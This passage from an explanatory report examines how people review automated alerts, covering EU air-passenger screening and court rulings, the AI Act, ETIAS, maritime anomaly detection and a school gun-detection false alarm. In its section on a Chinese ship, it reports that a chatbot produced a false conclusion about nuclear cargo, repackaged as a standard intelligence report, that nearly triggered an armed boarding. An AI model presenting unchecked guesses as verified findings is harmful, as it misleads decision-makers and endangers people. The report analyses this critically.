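| Share of hits dropped | 84% | 81% |

The Court of Justice of the EU (2022), citing the same review, said that "at least five out of six" hits, or 83 per cent, were incorrect in each year. That fits the 2018 figures but is slightly too high for 2019, and rounding doesn't explain the difference.

Not every hit that reviewers drop is "incorrect". They sometimes drop one that found the right person, because the person is wanted for something minor and the directive covers only terrorism and serious crime. Passing on a hit doesn't prove it right either, since the border police may stop the passenger and find nothing. The figures therefore don't give the actual positive predictive value. If every hit that the units passed on in 2019 was useful, about 19 per cent of all hits were. The real share was probably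 lower, but nobody can calculate it without feedback that the units lack. The figures also don't measure how many dangerous passengers the software missed.

Such small percentages show that the system affects few people, but not that the software flags the right ones. The European Commission argued that they show a targeted system that leaves nearly all honest travellers alone, but picking 0.59 per cent of passengers at random would affect just as few. The review's better evidence is its case studies, such as the arrest of an unknown passenger with 4 kilograms of heroin after a targeting rule matched the booking. These cases show that the system sometimes works, but not how often, because national authorities chose them. The Commission also warned that countries had not standardised their statistics and that coverage still varied.

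If a reviewer spent five minutes on each hit (an invented figure), the 5,900 hits from one million passengers would take one person about 490 hours, or roughly 12 working weeks. About 10 of those weeks would go to hits that the reviewer drops. If the number of hits doubled but the number of reviewers stayed the same, reviewers would have half as much time for each hit, and the border officer's screen might not show the difference.

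### Why the Court required human review

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether the directive was compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection. In June 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the directive seriously interfered with both rights because it subjected everyone who flies to continuous, untargeted screening. It nevertheless upheld the directive by reading its provisions narrowly.

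Screening relies on unverified data and on criteria written in advance, so it is bound to make mistakes, and the error rate was important to the Court's reasoning. A measure that interferes with rights must be suited to its purpose. The Court thought that the system met this test, even though most of its hits are wrong, because it had already identified dangerous passengers. But the Court added that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human review that follows. On this view, the review is part of what makes the screening lawful, and a country that lets the review become a formality weakens the legal basis for the whole system.

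The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) disagreed. Its *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* argues that five wrong hits in six should be ample evidence that the method is unsuitable. The error rate alone can't settle this, because dangerous passengers are presumably so rare that even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Whether the method is suitable depends on how much harm each false alarm does and how many real dangers the system finds. An officer who reads a booking and discards the hit intrudes less than one who questions a family at the gate. EDRi has a stronger point about the benefits, because the Court relied on the fact that screening had found some dangerous passengers, without knowing how many of the hits that units passed on had led to any result.

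The Court held that the unit must use the review to exclude discriminatory results as well as mistaken identities, and must not pass on a hit unless the review leaves a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Countries must give reviewers clear rules with objective criteria for making this judgement. Otherwise, whether the same hit leads to a passenger being stopped could depend on which officer is on duty or which country the plane lands in.

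Units must also keep records. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, the judgment was meant to ensure reliable documentation and self-monitoring, and it gave the result of the human review precedence over the automated one. A record of reasons allows a data protection officer or a judge to check whether the reviewer considered anything besides the hit. The directive separately requires a log of who consulted or disclosed passenger data, by name where possible. These records create an uneven risk for the reviewer, as they do for the nurse who overrides an alert. An officer who passes on a false hit may put a passenger through an unpleasant hour at the airport, but one who drops a true hit could be identified after an attack. Reviewers still dropped about four hits in five, so fear of blame can't have been overwhelming, though many of those hits may have been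 easy to dismiss because two people simply had the same name.

The Court of Justice of the EU also ruled that units may compare passenger data only with databases of people or objects that authorities are looking for, which rules out intelligence files and commercial data. Targeting rules must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as those against. They may not rely on characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin, even indirectly through neutral wording. Units must also revise the rules regularly in the light of experience to reduce the number of false hits, but this is hard to do when the police don't tell them which hits were false.

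### Self-learning systems and hidden rules

The Court barred units from applying targeting rules with self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that the directive requires criteria to be "pre-determined", which excludes criteria that a system rewrites as it runs. It also objected to the opacity of such systems. If nobody can find out why a program produced a hit, the reviewer has nothing to check the hit against, and a passenger who goes to court can't show that it was discriminatory.

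An officer can still give an unexplained hit a real review by assessing the passenger from scratch, just as a nurse can examine a patient without knowing why the sepsis score was high. But this works much better at a bedside, where the nurse can gather new evidence, than in an office where the officer has a booking and perhaps some old trips. It also does little about discrimination. An officer who sees passengers one at a time may find each of them slightly suspicious and never notice that nearly all come from the same community. Statisticians could look for such a pattern without understanding the model, but units have to delete data on ethnic origin and religion, which makes the pattern hard to measure. The risk that discrimination goes unnoticed seems the best support for the Court's view that someone must be able to read the criteria.

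The two reasons don't cover the same systems, however:

| Type of system | People fixed the criteria in advance | Reviewer can learn why a hit arose |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule, shown to the reviewer | Yes | Yes |
| Written rule, hidden from the reviewer | Yes | No |
| Trained model, frozen after approval | Arguably | Often not |
| Model that keeps changing itself | No | Often not |

The ruling clearly excludes only models that keep changing themselves. A government could argue that a frozen model's weights are pre-determined because engineers have fixed them, though the model may be just as hard to understand. The Court's second reason still counts against using a frozen model.

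A simple rule may not help the reviewer if nobody discloses it. Suppose a rule flags anyone who buys a one-way ticket less than a day before departure, pays in cash and has no checked baggage, and a woman flying to her father's funeral meets all three criteria. If the screen shows the rule, the reviewer knows what needs an innocent explanation and might find one in a return ticket booked separately with another airline. If the screen shows only "Criteria match, priority 2", the reviewer can't tell whether the route, the payment or the travel agent triggered the alert. Banning machine learning doesn't prevent this interface opacity.

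One advantage of the undisclosed rule is that a supervisor can look it up later and a judge can order the authorities to produce it. The Court's ruling on legal remedies uses this possibility. Authorities don't have to reveal the criteria to a passenger at the administrative stage, and they have a fair reason for secrecy, since smugglers who knew the criteria would book differently. But as Verfassungsblog quotes the judgment, the passenger must be "able to understand how those criteria and those programs work" in order to decide whether to sue. If the case reaches a court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. This can happen years after the flight, too late to help the officer who needed the rule that day.

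### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023 the same court decided a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German credit agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely people are to repay debts. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that only the bank had made a decision.

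The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made.

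The same reasoning can be applied to a reviewer who confirms nearly every hit. Suppose that 18 hits in 100 deserve to go to the police and that a reviewer passes on 97, at least 79 of them wrongly. An official has confirmed each one, but the outcome would have been almost the same without the review, so the software has in substance made the decision. If the border police then stop everyone whose name they receive, they have not made the decision either.

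This argument is an analogy, because the ban that the Court applied to SCHUFA is in the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not govern screening by the units. A separate directive on police data governs that screening and contains a similar ban. A court would also have to decide whether a few questions at passport control affect a passenger seriously enough for the ban to apply.

A high confirmation rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping hits. If 97 hits in 100 were correct, a careful reviewer would confirm about 97. To find out whether reviewers catch the software's errors, a supervisor could add hits known to be false to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. The EU-wide figures suggest that units as a whole were not rubber-stamping hits in 2018 and 2019, but an average could hide a unit that was. There are no comparable figures for how often the border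 police decline to act on a hit that a unit has confirmed.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out organisations' duties to the person who oversees a high-risk AI system. The Act classes many systems used in policing, border control, credit scoring and medicine as high-risk. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and puts its name on it, from the *deployer*, which uses it. For a passenger-screening model, the provider might be a software company and the deployer a passenger information unit.

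Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, which must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. An alert that reads "Criteria match, priority 2" would be hard to defend under these requirements if the system held the reasons and the display left them out. But the duty applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the article does not specify how long a reviewer should have for each alert or how many alerts are too many.

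Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The nurse in Nevada who noticed that his patient was on dialysis had the competence to question the sepsis protocol but not the authority to depart from it. A European hospital that named a nurse as the overseer of a high-risk system without giving her that authority would probably breach this article. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months if it controls them, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. It generally has to inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, though police use follows separate rules.

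Articles 14 and 26 place duties on organisations, not on the individual reviewer. An employer can still discipline a reviewer under its own rules, but it would find it harder to blame the reviewer alone if it had provided no training and the screen had shown no reasons for the alert. Fines likewise fall on providers and deployers, though each country decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

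Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Even then, the Act may not help passenger reviewers much. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and most targeting rules seem to be like that. The Court kept self-learning systems out of passenger screening because they are opaque, and the simpler rules that remain probably fall outside Article 14. Reviewers have to rely on the 2016 directive and the Court's interpretation of it, neither of which specifies what the screen must show.

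### ETIAS

The EU plans similar screening for travellers who don't need a visa. Under the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, or ETIAS, they will apply online for authorisation before visiting any of 30 European countries. The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026) lists some of the EU databases the system will search, which hold records of visas, police alerts, border crossings and criminal convictions.

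ETIAS will also use screening rules. Under the 2018 regulation that created it, software will compare each application with risk indicators for security, illegal immigration and epidemic disease. An indicator can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and type of job. These indicators describe the applicant, whereas the Court wanted the rules for air passengers to concentrate on how people prepare for and make a journey. An indicator covering men aged 20 to 29 from a certain city who have no higher education, for example, would produce a hit for every such applicant, so the hit could not help an official tell which of them are honest.

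If the software finds nothing, the applicant gets an authorisation automatically. If it produces a hit, staff at a central unit check that the hit belongs to the applicant, and an official in a member country then decides. The regulation forbids the official to refuse someone automatically because of a risk indicator and requires an individual assessment. The official can ask the applicant for documents and in some cases hold an interview, so they have a source of independent evidence that someone reviewing a flight booking lacks. Whether officials will have time to gather this evidence depends on the number of hits. A refused applicant will learn the general ground, such as a security risk, and can appeal.

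ETIAS is not yet operating. The Info Pack, dated February 2026, listed "ETIAS will start in 2027" among common media mistakes and gave the last quarter of 2026 as the correct date. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reported that the official website later dropped that date. *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, says that there was still no start date on 19 October 2026 and that the EU has given no official reason, but that reports in July blamed unfinished technical work and the strain of introducing a separate biometric system for recording border crossings. *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*, from the Serbian outlet Kurir, says that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has since told member countries that ETIAS will start in 2027, though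 the Commission has not set an exact date. Applications will be voluntary for at least the first six months.

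## Anomaly flags in maritime surveillance

Software can screen the records that ships leave, as it can those of air passengers, but a ship keeps moving while an official decides what its records mean. This official is a *watchkeeper*, who follows traffic on a screen ashore and can call a ship by radio, launch a rescue or send a patrol boat to look. Most ships on the screen are doing nothing wrong and need no help. An anomaly flag marks a ship that has broken a rule or departed from the usual traffic pattern, and the watchkeeper then has to work out whether it is smuggling, has a failed engine or is just travelling slowly.

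### Transponders, radar, cameras and satellites

Most of the data come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. Alexandra Hall, in *Maritime security technologies and coastal neo-fortification*, gives its range as about 40 nautical miles. Passenger ships and larger cargo ships must carry it, but most small boats don't have to. Crews can also switch the transponder off or broadcast another ship's identity.

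Radar detects objects whether or not they transmit. It sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, but sea waves also produce echoes, which can hide a small boat. A camera can show what the object is if it points at the right place and there is no fog. At least eight towers made by Anduril, an American defence company, now stand on the southern English coast and combine radar with cameras. Hall quotes an Anduril engineer who explained, speaking about aircraft, that the radar's margin of error can be wider than the camera's view. The camera therefore has to search around the spot where the radar places the object, and may find nothing.

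Satellites cover water beyond the reach of towers. One technique scans a large area with low-resolution radar, then points a higher-resolution camera at anything interesting. Satellite radar can also detect a vessel's wake, but slow vessels are harder to find this way because their wakes are smaller.

Software tries to match these signals to one another. A radar track with no matching transponder signal is a "dark target", and such targets are often what security agencies most want to find. The term covers fishing boats too small to need a transponder as well as smugglers' boats.

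A watchkeeper could not do this matching by eye. If the screen shows 500 ships and the watchkeeper looks at each for ten seconds, one round takes 83 minutes. In that time, a ship travelling at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour) covers almost 17 nautical miles. Hall quotes a practitioner who complained that a viewer cannot tell from a screen full of dots what the ships intend.

### Stated rules and learned patterns

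The simpler way to raise a flag is to write a rule. One rule might flag any large ship that radar has followed for 30 minutes without a transponder signal. Another might flag two ships that stay within 500 metres of each other for 20 minutes, far from port and nearly stationary, because they could be transferring cargo. The screen can show such a rule in a few words, so the watchkeeper knows what needs an explanation. Many possible explanations are innocent. A receiver may have failed, a master may have switched off the transponder to avoid pirates, or one ship may be refuelling the other.

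Rules catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated. The other method learns from past traffic what is usual for a place, a time of day and a type of ship, and flags whatever departs from it. *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) describes design workshops in which experts discussed what such a system for the Swedish coast should detect. They wanted it to compare a ship with its own voyage plan and with similar ships, and to recognise from past data when a ship routinely makes the same deviation.

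That last request would spare the watchkeeper many pointless flags, but it could also suppress useful ones. If a ferry cuts the same corner close to a rock every morning, the system will learn that this is normal for that ferry, whether or not it is safe. Workshop participants acknowledged that a routine deviation can still increase the risk.

### How a storm can hide a slow ship

A simple anomaly score measures how many standard deviations a reading lies from the mean. For a ship's speed, the score is (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *x* is the ship's speed, *μ* is the mean speed in the lane and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely speeds vary around the mean. Suppose ships in a lane average 12 knots with a standard deviation of 2, and the system flags any score above 3 or below −3. A ship doing 5 knots scores (5 − 12) / 2, or −3.5, so a red icon appears.

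Now suppose the system learned the lane's speeds over two weeks that included a week of storms. Ships slowed, some more than others, so the mean is 10 knots and the standard deviation is 3. The same ship at the same speed scores (5 − 10) / 3, or about −1.7, and the watchkeeper sees nothing unusual.

These figures would arise if half the readings came from stormy days on which ships averaged 8 knots with a standard deviation of about 2.45. That gives three possible reference periods:

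| Reference period | Mean speed (knots) | Standard deviation | Score at 5 knots | Slow ships flagged below | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm week | 12 | 2 | −3.5 | 6 knots | Red icon |
| Both weeks | 10 | 3 | −1.7 | 1 knot | Nothing |
| Stormy week | 8 | 2.45 | −1.2 | about 0.7 knots | Nothing |

When the reference period includes both weeks, the system flags a ship as slow only if it is almost stationary. A ship with a failing engine could travel at 5 knots all afternoon without being flagged.

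Leaving the storm out of the reference data doesn't solve the problem, because a calm-weather reference is wrong in bad weather. If speeds roughly follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the ships in the next storm will be doing less than 6 knots and will turn red at the same time, just when the watchkeeper is busiest. The system could keep separate references for calm and rough weather, but it would need weather data for the lane, and the watchkeeper would need to know which reference was in use.

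Mixing types of ship causes a similar error. A ferry that slows from its normal 20 knots to 12 has lost 40% of its speed, yet it scores zero in this lane. The icon is also the same for a ship that is much too slow and one that is much too fast, since 5 knots and 19 knots are equally far from 12.

On a bell curve, a limit of 3 standard deviations would flag about 27 in every 10,000 ordinary readings. If the system scores 500 ships every ten minutes during a 12-hour watch, it makes 36,000 checks and raises about 97 flags even if nothing is wrong. Many would be repeats, because a ship that is slow now will probably still be slow in ten minutes. A designer could suppress those repeats. But real speeds don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the true number of flags could be much higher or lower.

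Most of this could fit in a label beside the icon, such as "5 knots; usual here 12, give or take 2; reference 1 to 7 May". A watchkeeper who reads the label knows why the ship is red and can ask whether the comparison is fair. Showing the reference for a ship with no anomaly flag is harder, because the watchkeeper has no reason to click on it. A note that the current reference period includes a storm would at least warn the watchkeeper that a slow ship may not turn red.

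### Volunteers on the British coast

Hall studied people who watch the sea directly. A volunteer organisation staffs more than 50 lookout stations around Britain during daylight, some of them in abandoned coastguard buildings. She interviewed over 20 of the volunteers, spoke to technology developers, and spent more than seven weeks observing at the stations and at small ports including Hull and Grimsby. She also read product specifications and published research on how maritime surveillance systems work, because companies and governments keep many operational details secret.

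The volunteers in Hall's study watch for kayakers without lifejackets, badly rigged boats, inexperienced crews and unusual landings. Their logs record "regulars", such as local fishing boats and swimming clubs, and knowing them helps the volunteers notice when something is out of place. Many spent their working lives at sea. They move between the window and a screen of transponder signals, where they can click on a ship to find its destination. One volunteer said they could only really pick up an incident within about a mile.

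They also told Hall that remote sensors miss the small boats and people in trouble that matter most on this coast. One complained that coastguard staff, who now coordinate rescues from a few centres, are "just sitting in a box" and often lack experience at sea. These volunteers keep a visual watch themselves, so they could be expected to defend it, but their complaint about small boats is consistent with the limits of transponders and radar.

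Hall writes that when an automatic alert reaches a control centre such as Britain's Joint Maritime Security Centre, staff see the target as a lone icon, produced by comparisons with thousands of other movements. She thinks the display tends to hide the fog, waves and turbulence in which the sensors found the target. Drawing on the political geographer Louise Amoore, she adds that a threshold reflects someone's judgement about what is useful to detect. For example, it might be set to find small boats rather than a child in danger.

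Hall's interpretation rests on documents, interviews and theory. In her account of her methods, she doesn't mention observing work at the Joint Maritime Security Centre or report asking watchkeepers there what they can open by clicking the icon. A click may bring up the radar picture and the weather. Her argument about thresholds is stronger because it would hold for any display. The speed example shows how much can depend on the choice of reference period, which nobody would think of as political.

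Like an automated system, a volunteer compares a boat with a learned pattern. When a retired sailor finds a boat "odd", nobody can inspect the threshold in his head. But he can keep watching the boat, allow for the wind he can feel, and explain what struck him about it if a watchkeeper telephones to ask why he reported it.

For a watchkeeper who sees a red icon, the volunteers' main value may be as independent evidence. Hall reports that the coastguard sometimes asks them to look out for drifting vessels. A volunteer who can see the slow ship's crew hauling in nets can resolve the question in one telephone call, while a better anomaly score might not. Volunteers can do this only in daylight and close to a station, so they cannot help with most of the sea.

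### Four Swedish operators

On 23 July 2018 the car carrier *Makassar Highway* ran aground off Västervik in Sweden after leaving its planned route. The officer on watch was alone on the bridge, and investigators concluded that he was disoriented and partly incapacitated. Staff at a *vessel traffic service*, which monitors ships and advises them by radio, noticed that the ship seemed to have stopped. Although it was outside their area, they alerted the rescue centre, which called the ship and confirmed the grounding.

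According to Praetorius and colleagues, only about 10 per cent of Sweden's coastline has a vessel traffic service or a ship reporting system. In their AUTOMON project, they examined whether software could monitor the rest and warn operators ashore in time to prevent an accident. They began with 759 incidents from 2016 to 2019. After they excluded accidents to individuals, small vessels, technical failures and similar cases, 35 groundings and 5 collisions remained. Only four of these had been investigated in enough detail to analyse, which is very little evidence for judging how often an early flag would have helped.

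Working operators said they already look at a ship's course and speed, whether the speed suits its size and type, and its position in the channel. They also listen to the crew, because one that answers slowly, speaks unclearly or fails to repeat back an instruction may be about to make a mistake. A score computed from the ship's track doesn't include how the crew communicates, so an operator may rightly worry about a ship that the software rates as normal.

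Four operators from two centres then tried out a workstation with three screens. The first showed all the traffic along the coast. The second showed a chart with a text box that marked the anomaly and suggested a solution. The third showed details such as the ship's speed, size and draught. A researcher elsewhere in the room controlled the alerts, and no detection software was running. This is a common way to test an idea before building it. Each operator faced one grounding and one collision in a session of about 20 minutes.

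The operators liked the idea, mainly because an early warning would give them more time. One imagined being tired at four in the morning and letting the system send a first message while he or she wrote a better one. But the grounding happened within two minutes of the start, and the operators wanted 10 to 15 minutes. They found the suggested messages too brief to help a ship much, and warned that an inaccurate message could make matters worse. Somebody would also have to check that the crew had received the message and was acting on it.

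Operators wanted to know how the system had identified an anomaly and what its suggestion was based on, so that they could judge whether another response would be better. They asked for recordings of radio traffic and a way to replay what the ship had been doing before the alert. Replay is a sensible remedy when an alert appears only as an icon. An operator who replays half an hour of a ship's movements can see a gradual loss of speed that a single score would not reveal, without needing to understand the model.

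The operators also worried about responsibility. Each is assigned an area and knows it well. If an alert comes from somewhere else on the coast, should they leave the ships in their own area unwatched to deal with it? What if both need attention at once? The operators thought the system would require a legal mandate, more geographical knowledge and set rules about priorities. They also feared that they would end up waiting for alarms instead of giving ships information before it is needed.

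Only four people took part, and three of them had attended the earlier workshops, so they may have been more ready than most to see the point of the design. The scenarios contained no long stretches of ordinary traffic, and both dangers were real, so the study offers no evidence about how operators would respond to repeated false flags in one night. It is useful mainly for identifying questions that a developer might have missed, and the questions about responsibility probably matter more than the layout of the screens.

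Praetorius and colleagues summarise earlier research that also gives reason for caution. One study found that a low level of automation made operators' work more proactive and helped most in light traffic, but gave less support when time was short. Another found that extra information from electronic navigation services could add uncertainty to the exchange between ship and shore.

### Ranking flags by what is at stake

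An anomaly score measures how unusual a ship is, and a list sorted by score puts the most unusual ship first. An alternative is to rank flags by their likely impact on the mission of the people who receive them. In an invented example, two ships each have a 5 per cent chance of being in trouble. Ship A has the more extreme score, −3.5 compared with −3.1 for Ship B, but it is in open water and could drift for ten hours without hitting anything. Ship B is 20 minutes from a reef, so a rescue service should call it first.

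To rank ships this way, the system needs a chart, the ship's course and some estimate of what would be lost. It also has to apply the ranking before it filters ships by score. Otherwise, if Ship B scores −1.7 because the reference period included a storm, it never reaches the list, however close it is to the reef. A designer could avoid this by using a lower limit near rocks, but that would cause more false alarms there.

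The ranking also depends on the agency's mission. A kayak drifting out to sea belongs at the top of a rescue service's list and near the bottom of a customs agency's. When several agencies share one picture, as at the Joint Maritime Security Centre, a single ranking would impose one agency's priorities on the others. Hall's worry about thresholds that flag small boats but miss a child in danger applies even more strongly here. Separate rankings for each agency would be fairer, and each alert should show the reason for its rank, such as "20 minutes from reef".

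### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN first reported the incident that September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The intelligence report was an analyst's written assessment, and no system had flagged the ship's movements as unusual, so the case is not evidence about how well anomaly detection works. It is relevant because the people who had to act on the report had as little access to the underlying evidence as a watchkeeper who sees a red icon on a screen.

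Ynetnews, in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, relays CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications from classified databases and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, the kind commanders are used to trusting, and sent it out.

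Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had almost started a war.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The risk of war is one source's judgement, though boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been dangerous.

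An intelligence report is much longer than an alert, but the extra text didn't help its readers because it described a conclusion and not the work behind it. The familiar format may have made things worse by making a chatbot's guess look like a checked finding. Somebody with access to the underlying work looked at it in time to stop the boarding. Unlike a Patriot crew, officials had time for this check, but they still left it until the aircraft had taken off.

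A short note at the top of the report naming the chatbot and the manifest passage it had interpreted would have shown readers where to look. No common rule seems to require one. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* cites experts who said that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards and have no single standard for verifying the output. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, another account of CNN's story, some older intelligence officials thought AI had put analysts under pressure to work faster. Several sources said that younger analysts were the most likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. That may be true, but it also suits the commanders who launched the aircraft before anyone had examined the report closely.

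### Who answers for a wrongful stop

If a false alert leads a navy to stop an innocent ship, the navy's state is the first to answer for it under international law. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship on the high seas may normally board a foreign merchant ship only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one of a few things, such as piracy, slave trading or having no nationality. The convention's list does not include unusual speed or a silent transponder. Other treaties, the ship's home country or the laws of war may give further powers, and a country has wider powers in its own coastal waters.

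Whether an anomaly flag could help establish reasonable grounds is unsettled. An officer who knows that the ship has changed its name twice and is broadcasting another ship's identity can give a court reasons for acting, but one who knows only that the icon turned red cannot. There is therefore a legal as well as a practical case for showing officers the reasons behind a flag, much as there was for the officers who screen air passengers, who need a reasonable suspicion before they pass on a hit.

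The convention also requires compensation if the suspicion was unfounded and the ship had done nothing to justify the suspicion. A government might argue that the master justified it by switching off the transponder, and the owner might reply that the master was hiding from pirates. Even a good claim may be difficult to pursue, because warships are generally immune from foreign courts, and the suspected ship's home country may have to take up the matter diplomatically.

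The software supplier is harder to hold liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets only individuals claim compensation, so a sailor injured in a boarding might be able to use it, but a shipping company that lost a week's trade could not. The shipping company would have to rely on other law, and the agency would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. In Britain, where the directive doesn't apply, the main product liability law dates from 1987 and leaves it unclear whether software by itself is a product.

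The EU's AI Act may not fill the gap either. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Among border-control systems, it classes as high-risk those intended to detect, recognise or identify people, but a government could argue that a system that tracks boats detects only vessels. That argument would be hard to make if the government bought the system to find migrants, though the Act's wording doesn't rule it out.

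### Who answers for a missed rescue

The master of a ship remains responsible for navigating it safely, because a vessel traffic service only gives advice. But an accident inquiry may also consider what the operator ashore did. In two of the Swedish accidents that Praetorius and colleagues examined, official reports listed a lack of information or action from the shore as a contributing factor. Information about the ship's deviation had been available, but nobody had used it in time. Such a finding doesn't make anyone legally liable, but an operator named in the report may still feel blamed.

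AUTOMON would provide much more information about water that nobody now monitors. If *Makassar Highway* had run aground unmonitored, few people would have blamed an operator responsible for a different area. But if a text box about the ship had been on that operator's screen for ten minutes, people would first have asked why nobody called the ship. The software could therefore increase what an operator has to answer for without any change in the law, which is a good reason to agree on the mandate before turning the system on.

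English courts have been reluctant to hold rescuers liable for failing to help. After four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the company that ran the activity centre argued that the coastguard had mishandled the search and should share the cost of compensation. In 1997 the High Court held that the coastguard owed no duty of care in such an operation unless it directly caused more harm than would have occurred without its intervention.

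On that approach, ignoring a true flag would probably not make the coastguard liable in negligence, but acting on a false one might. If a watchkeeper passed on the software's suggestion to turn left and the ship hit a rock it would otherwise have missed, the advice would have caused the harm. A poor message, which the Swedish operators feared could make matters worse, could therefore also create legal liability. A court might also distinguish a rescue from routine traffic advice, and it is uncertain how it would treat a message composed by software and approved by a tired operator.

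Human rights law could lead to a different result for an ignored flag. The European Convention on Human Rights can require a state to take reasonable steps when its authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life. It is unclear whether one red icon among 97 would mean the authorities ought to have known. That might depend on how often such icons had been accurate, and on whether the agency had given the watchkeeper enough time and staff to check them.

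In any of these cases, investigators would want to know what the watchkeeper saw. The replay that the Swedish operators requested would help investigators too, but only if it preserves the alerts as they appeared on the screen. If it showed only the ships' tracks, investigators who already know how the voyage ended would easily see an engine failing over half an hour. They would not see that the reference period included a storm or that the icon never turned red.

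## The gun-detection alert at Kenwood High School

In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a Maryland school mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. School safety staff looked at the alert and cancelled it within two minutes. Eleven minutes later the principal reported it to a police officer, and police held four teenagers at gunpoint. State investigators then had to establish what the principal had seen on her phone. The alert warned of a possible gun and included a picture, so she had more evidence than a Patriot crew or an officer with a flight booking.

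### From camera frame to text message

Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, makes the software, Gun Detect, which works with a school's existing cameras. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) reports that Baltimore County's school board approved a contract in August 2023, worth $2.66 million up to May 2027. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) describes the project as the largest of its kind in the country. All 165 of the county's public schools had the software by the spring of 2024. The district says more than 7,000 cameras are connected, while the state's Inspector General for Education later reported 9,500.

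The software searches video frames for people and the objects around them. When it finds a possible weapon, it estimates how likely a threat is (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Images that score above a set threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff. If a reviewer approves an image, the system notifies the school staff and police on a list. The notification can include video, an enlarged image with the suspected weapon highlighted, and the alert's status.

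The district then does a second review. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its Department of School Safety either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody takes further action. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

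Two organisations are therefore supposed to look at the picture before any police officer sets off. But the messages go out after the first review and before the second, so a principal learns that somebody at her school may have a gun at the same time as the people who must check whether that is true.

### Nineteen minutes in October

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The table combines the district's timeline with one detail from the lawsuit the four students filed a year later, as IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports it.

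| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert | District's timeline |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police officer who works with schools review the alert and cancel it | District's timeline |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | District's timeline |
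| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers | Students' allegation |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | District's timeline |

The students allege that at least six police cars came, and that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* draws on body-camera footage of the search, but places the cancellation after the search. The district and the students agree that the cancellation came before the principal's report, so CBS probably has the order wrong.

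The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived 17 minutes after the alert was cancelled, and a phone call at almost any point in between could have stopped the response.

### What the principal's phone showed

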